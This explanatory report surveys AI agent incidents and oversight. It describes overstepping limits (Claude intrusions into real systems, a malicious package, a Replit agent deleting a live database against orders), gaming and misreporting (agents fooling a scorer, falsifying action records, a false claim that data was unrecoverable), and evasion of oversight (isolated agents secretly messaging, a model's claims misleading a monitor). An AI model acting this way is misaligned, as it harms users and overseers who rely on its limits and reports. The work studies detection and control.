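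Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip along with other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web tool. Some involved websites run by federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

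*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent another false tip from a test, but it makes it harder to learn how Claude behaves on real websites, which customers' agents still use.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They also found a way to leave messages for one another.

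METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The main message board started on the evening of July 8, and over 50 agents joined within a few hours. On July 11 agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, which wound down on July 12 after many of the runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, so it is unclear whether anybody stopped them.

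The board was active for more than two days before the attack. METR's report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so it is a better guide to what the agents did than to when their supervisors found out.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds, which is faster than anyone could have read them. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 583 hours. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so any message between them was evidence of a fault, and a supervisor didn't need to understand it. A detector could have worked like the drop wire on a loom, which responds to a broken thread regardless of the cloth's quality. It would have been harder to build than a drop wire, though, because the agents sent the messages through a service that they also needed for ordinary work.

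The records reviewed afterward were not always accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions, though only on a small scale. No machine in the factory cases altered its own inspection records.

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to PBS. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations, and later a fourth. Claude's task in each test was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly.

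The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic reports that the runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Someone checking every eight hours would have had at least one chance to intervene in each run. But Anthropic believed the tests were sealed off, so it had little reason to look for damage outside them.

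| Incident | Found | Detection delay | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in January 2026 | August | About seven months | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of the other three intrusions, in April | July | About three months | The company searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip on July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Not explained in the police or press accounts |

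The July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January intrusion because Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the tests that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. If the agent had been able to stop and call for help, as a Toyota worker could with an andon, Anthropic might have discovered the faulty setup seven months earlier.

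Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of behavior and set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It has also given METR access to investigate all four incidents.

### A deleted database

Finding a mistake quickly doesn't always help. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the software firm Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin noticed the same day and publicly described the deletion.

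By then the deletion was complete. Even an instant alarm would have come too late, because a deletion does all its damage in one step, just as one badly drilled hole damaged the Pensacola hub. Faster detection does help with a lathe that makes bad parts, where halving the detection delay halves the scrap.

Lemkin recovered the data from a stored copy, although the agent had told him that he couldn't. The loss would have been permanent if he had believed the agent or if there had been no copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate live databases from development databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

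These remedies limit what an agent can destroy, which matters more when people auto-approve its actions, as experienced Claude Code users often do. A firm could also require approval only for irreversible actions, which might keep the requests few enough for people to read.

### Which mistakes become public

These incidents include only mistakes that someone found and someone decided to publish. Mistakes that nobody has found yet are missing, so the published delays leave out the longest ones. If an agent made a mistake in November 2026 and its developer took seven months to notice, the case would not appear until June 2027.

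The sample also leaves out many short delays. A programmer who sees an agent edit the wrong file and reverses the change a minute later has no reason to write a report. We therefore can't use the delays in the table to estimate how long an agent's mistakes usually last.

The number of reports also doesn't show whose agents behave worst. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. A small firm that deletes its logs every month might have more incidents and never discover any.

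### Automatic checks on agents

A person would need about 4,000 working years to read 481 million transcripts at one minute each. Anthropic therefore used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Reading those would still have taken a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

A search like this finds mistakes only after they have happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added in August 2026, that checks actions during a test. If a model tries to escape the test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It combines a stop motion with an andon, but it probably wouldn't have caught the false police tip, because Claude was supposed to use the web for that task.

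Anthropic also tested whether its automatic checks would have caught the three intrusions it found first:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this behavior reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers used in Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

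These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built some of the checks after the incidents, and they may miss new kinds of faults, as a loom's stop motions can.

The missed incident was also the most serious. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The monitor and the model relied on the same account of events, so they made the same mistake. Poor drying could have spoiled two dye inspections of the same engine hub in the same way. A check on whether the test computer could reach the internet would not have depended on anything the model wrote.

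The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

Automatic checks don't remove the need for human attention either, since someone has to deal with the alerts. The four incidents involved seven runs. If the second stage of the scan had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to find those seven among about 920 false alarms. A reviewer who had dismissed the first 200 alerts might be quick to dismiss the next, even if it was real.

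### Agents that check less in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often checked less than a single agent did, though a developer might hope that agents working together would catch one another's mistakes.

One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

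Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine that used the same model. A manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did, which would be a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

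The order changed on another task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on the next.

To find out why teams did worse on the sepsis task, another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do all three less. The table shows how much each arrangement improved the share of sepsis cases caught over the ordinary team, and how much of that gain these three behaviors explain statistically.

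| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it set out what a safe program had to do. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, though it didn't make them test more. Having both the lead and the document was most reliable, but on the recommender task it only partly closed the gap for one model.

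Reviews by a specialist, another coder or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A coder working on one part of the program is a bit like an operator at one station of a transfer line, who can do the job properly even if the finished engine block is wrong.

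For the single agent, testing and noticing account for only about 30% of the gain, but including fixing raises the figure to 84%, so much of the difference may come from what agents did about harm they had already seen. This is a statistical pattern, not proof of cause. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence. On the recommender task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

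All the models came from Anthropic, and both programming tasks required a choice between safety and another goal. Teams might do better on work where the goals don't conflict. Still, the remedy is easy to try, since it mostly means giving one agent a different job.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, override the system's output and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

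Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to watch the systems continuously, and it sets no general limit on how long a problem can go undetected. These organizations must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months might be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion and needed old transcripts to do it.

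These duties have not taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents are generally not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have applied in the case of Lemkin's database even if it had been in force.

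The main commitment in the United States is voluntary. Technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and ABC News reports that he called it "morally binding." According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which ones to apply.

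METR's investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of what such auditors will need. Its team planned to spend two days at the company but went back twice, partly because its first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It still acknowledges that in some editing decisions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that depends on the company for its fee would have more reason to be careful about what it publishes.

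Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The wider access may matter more than the time, because an auditor who saw only the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search would have missed the January intrusion too.
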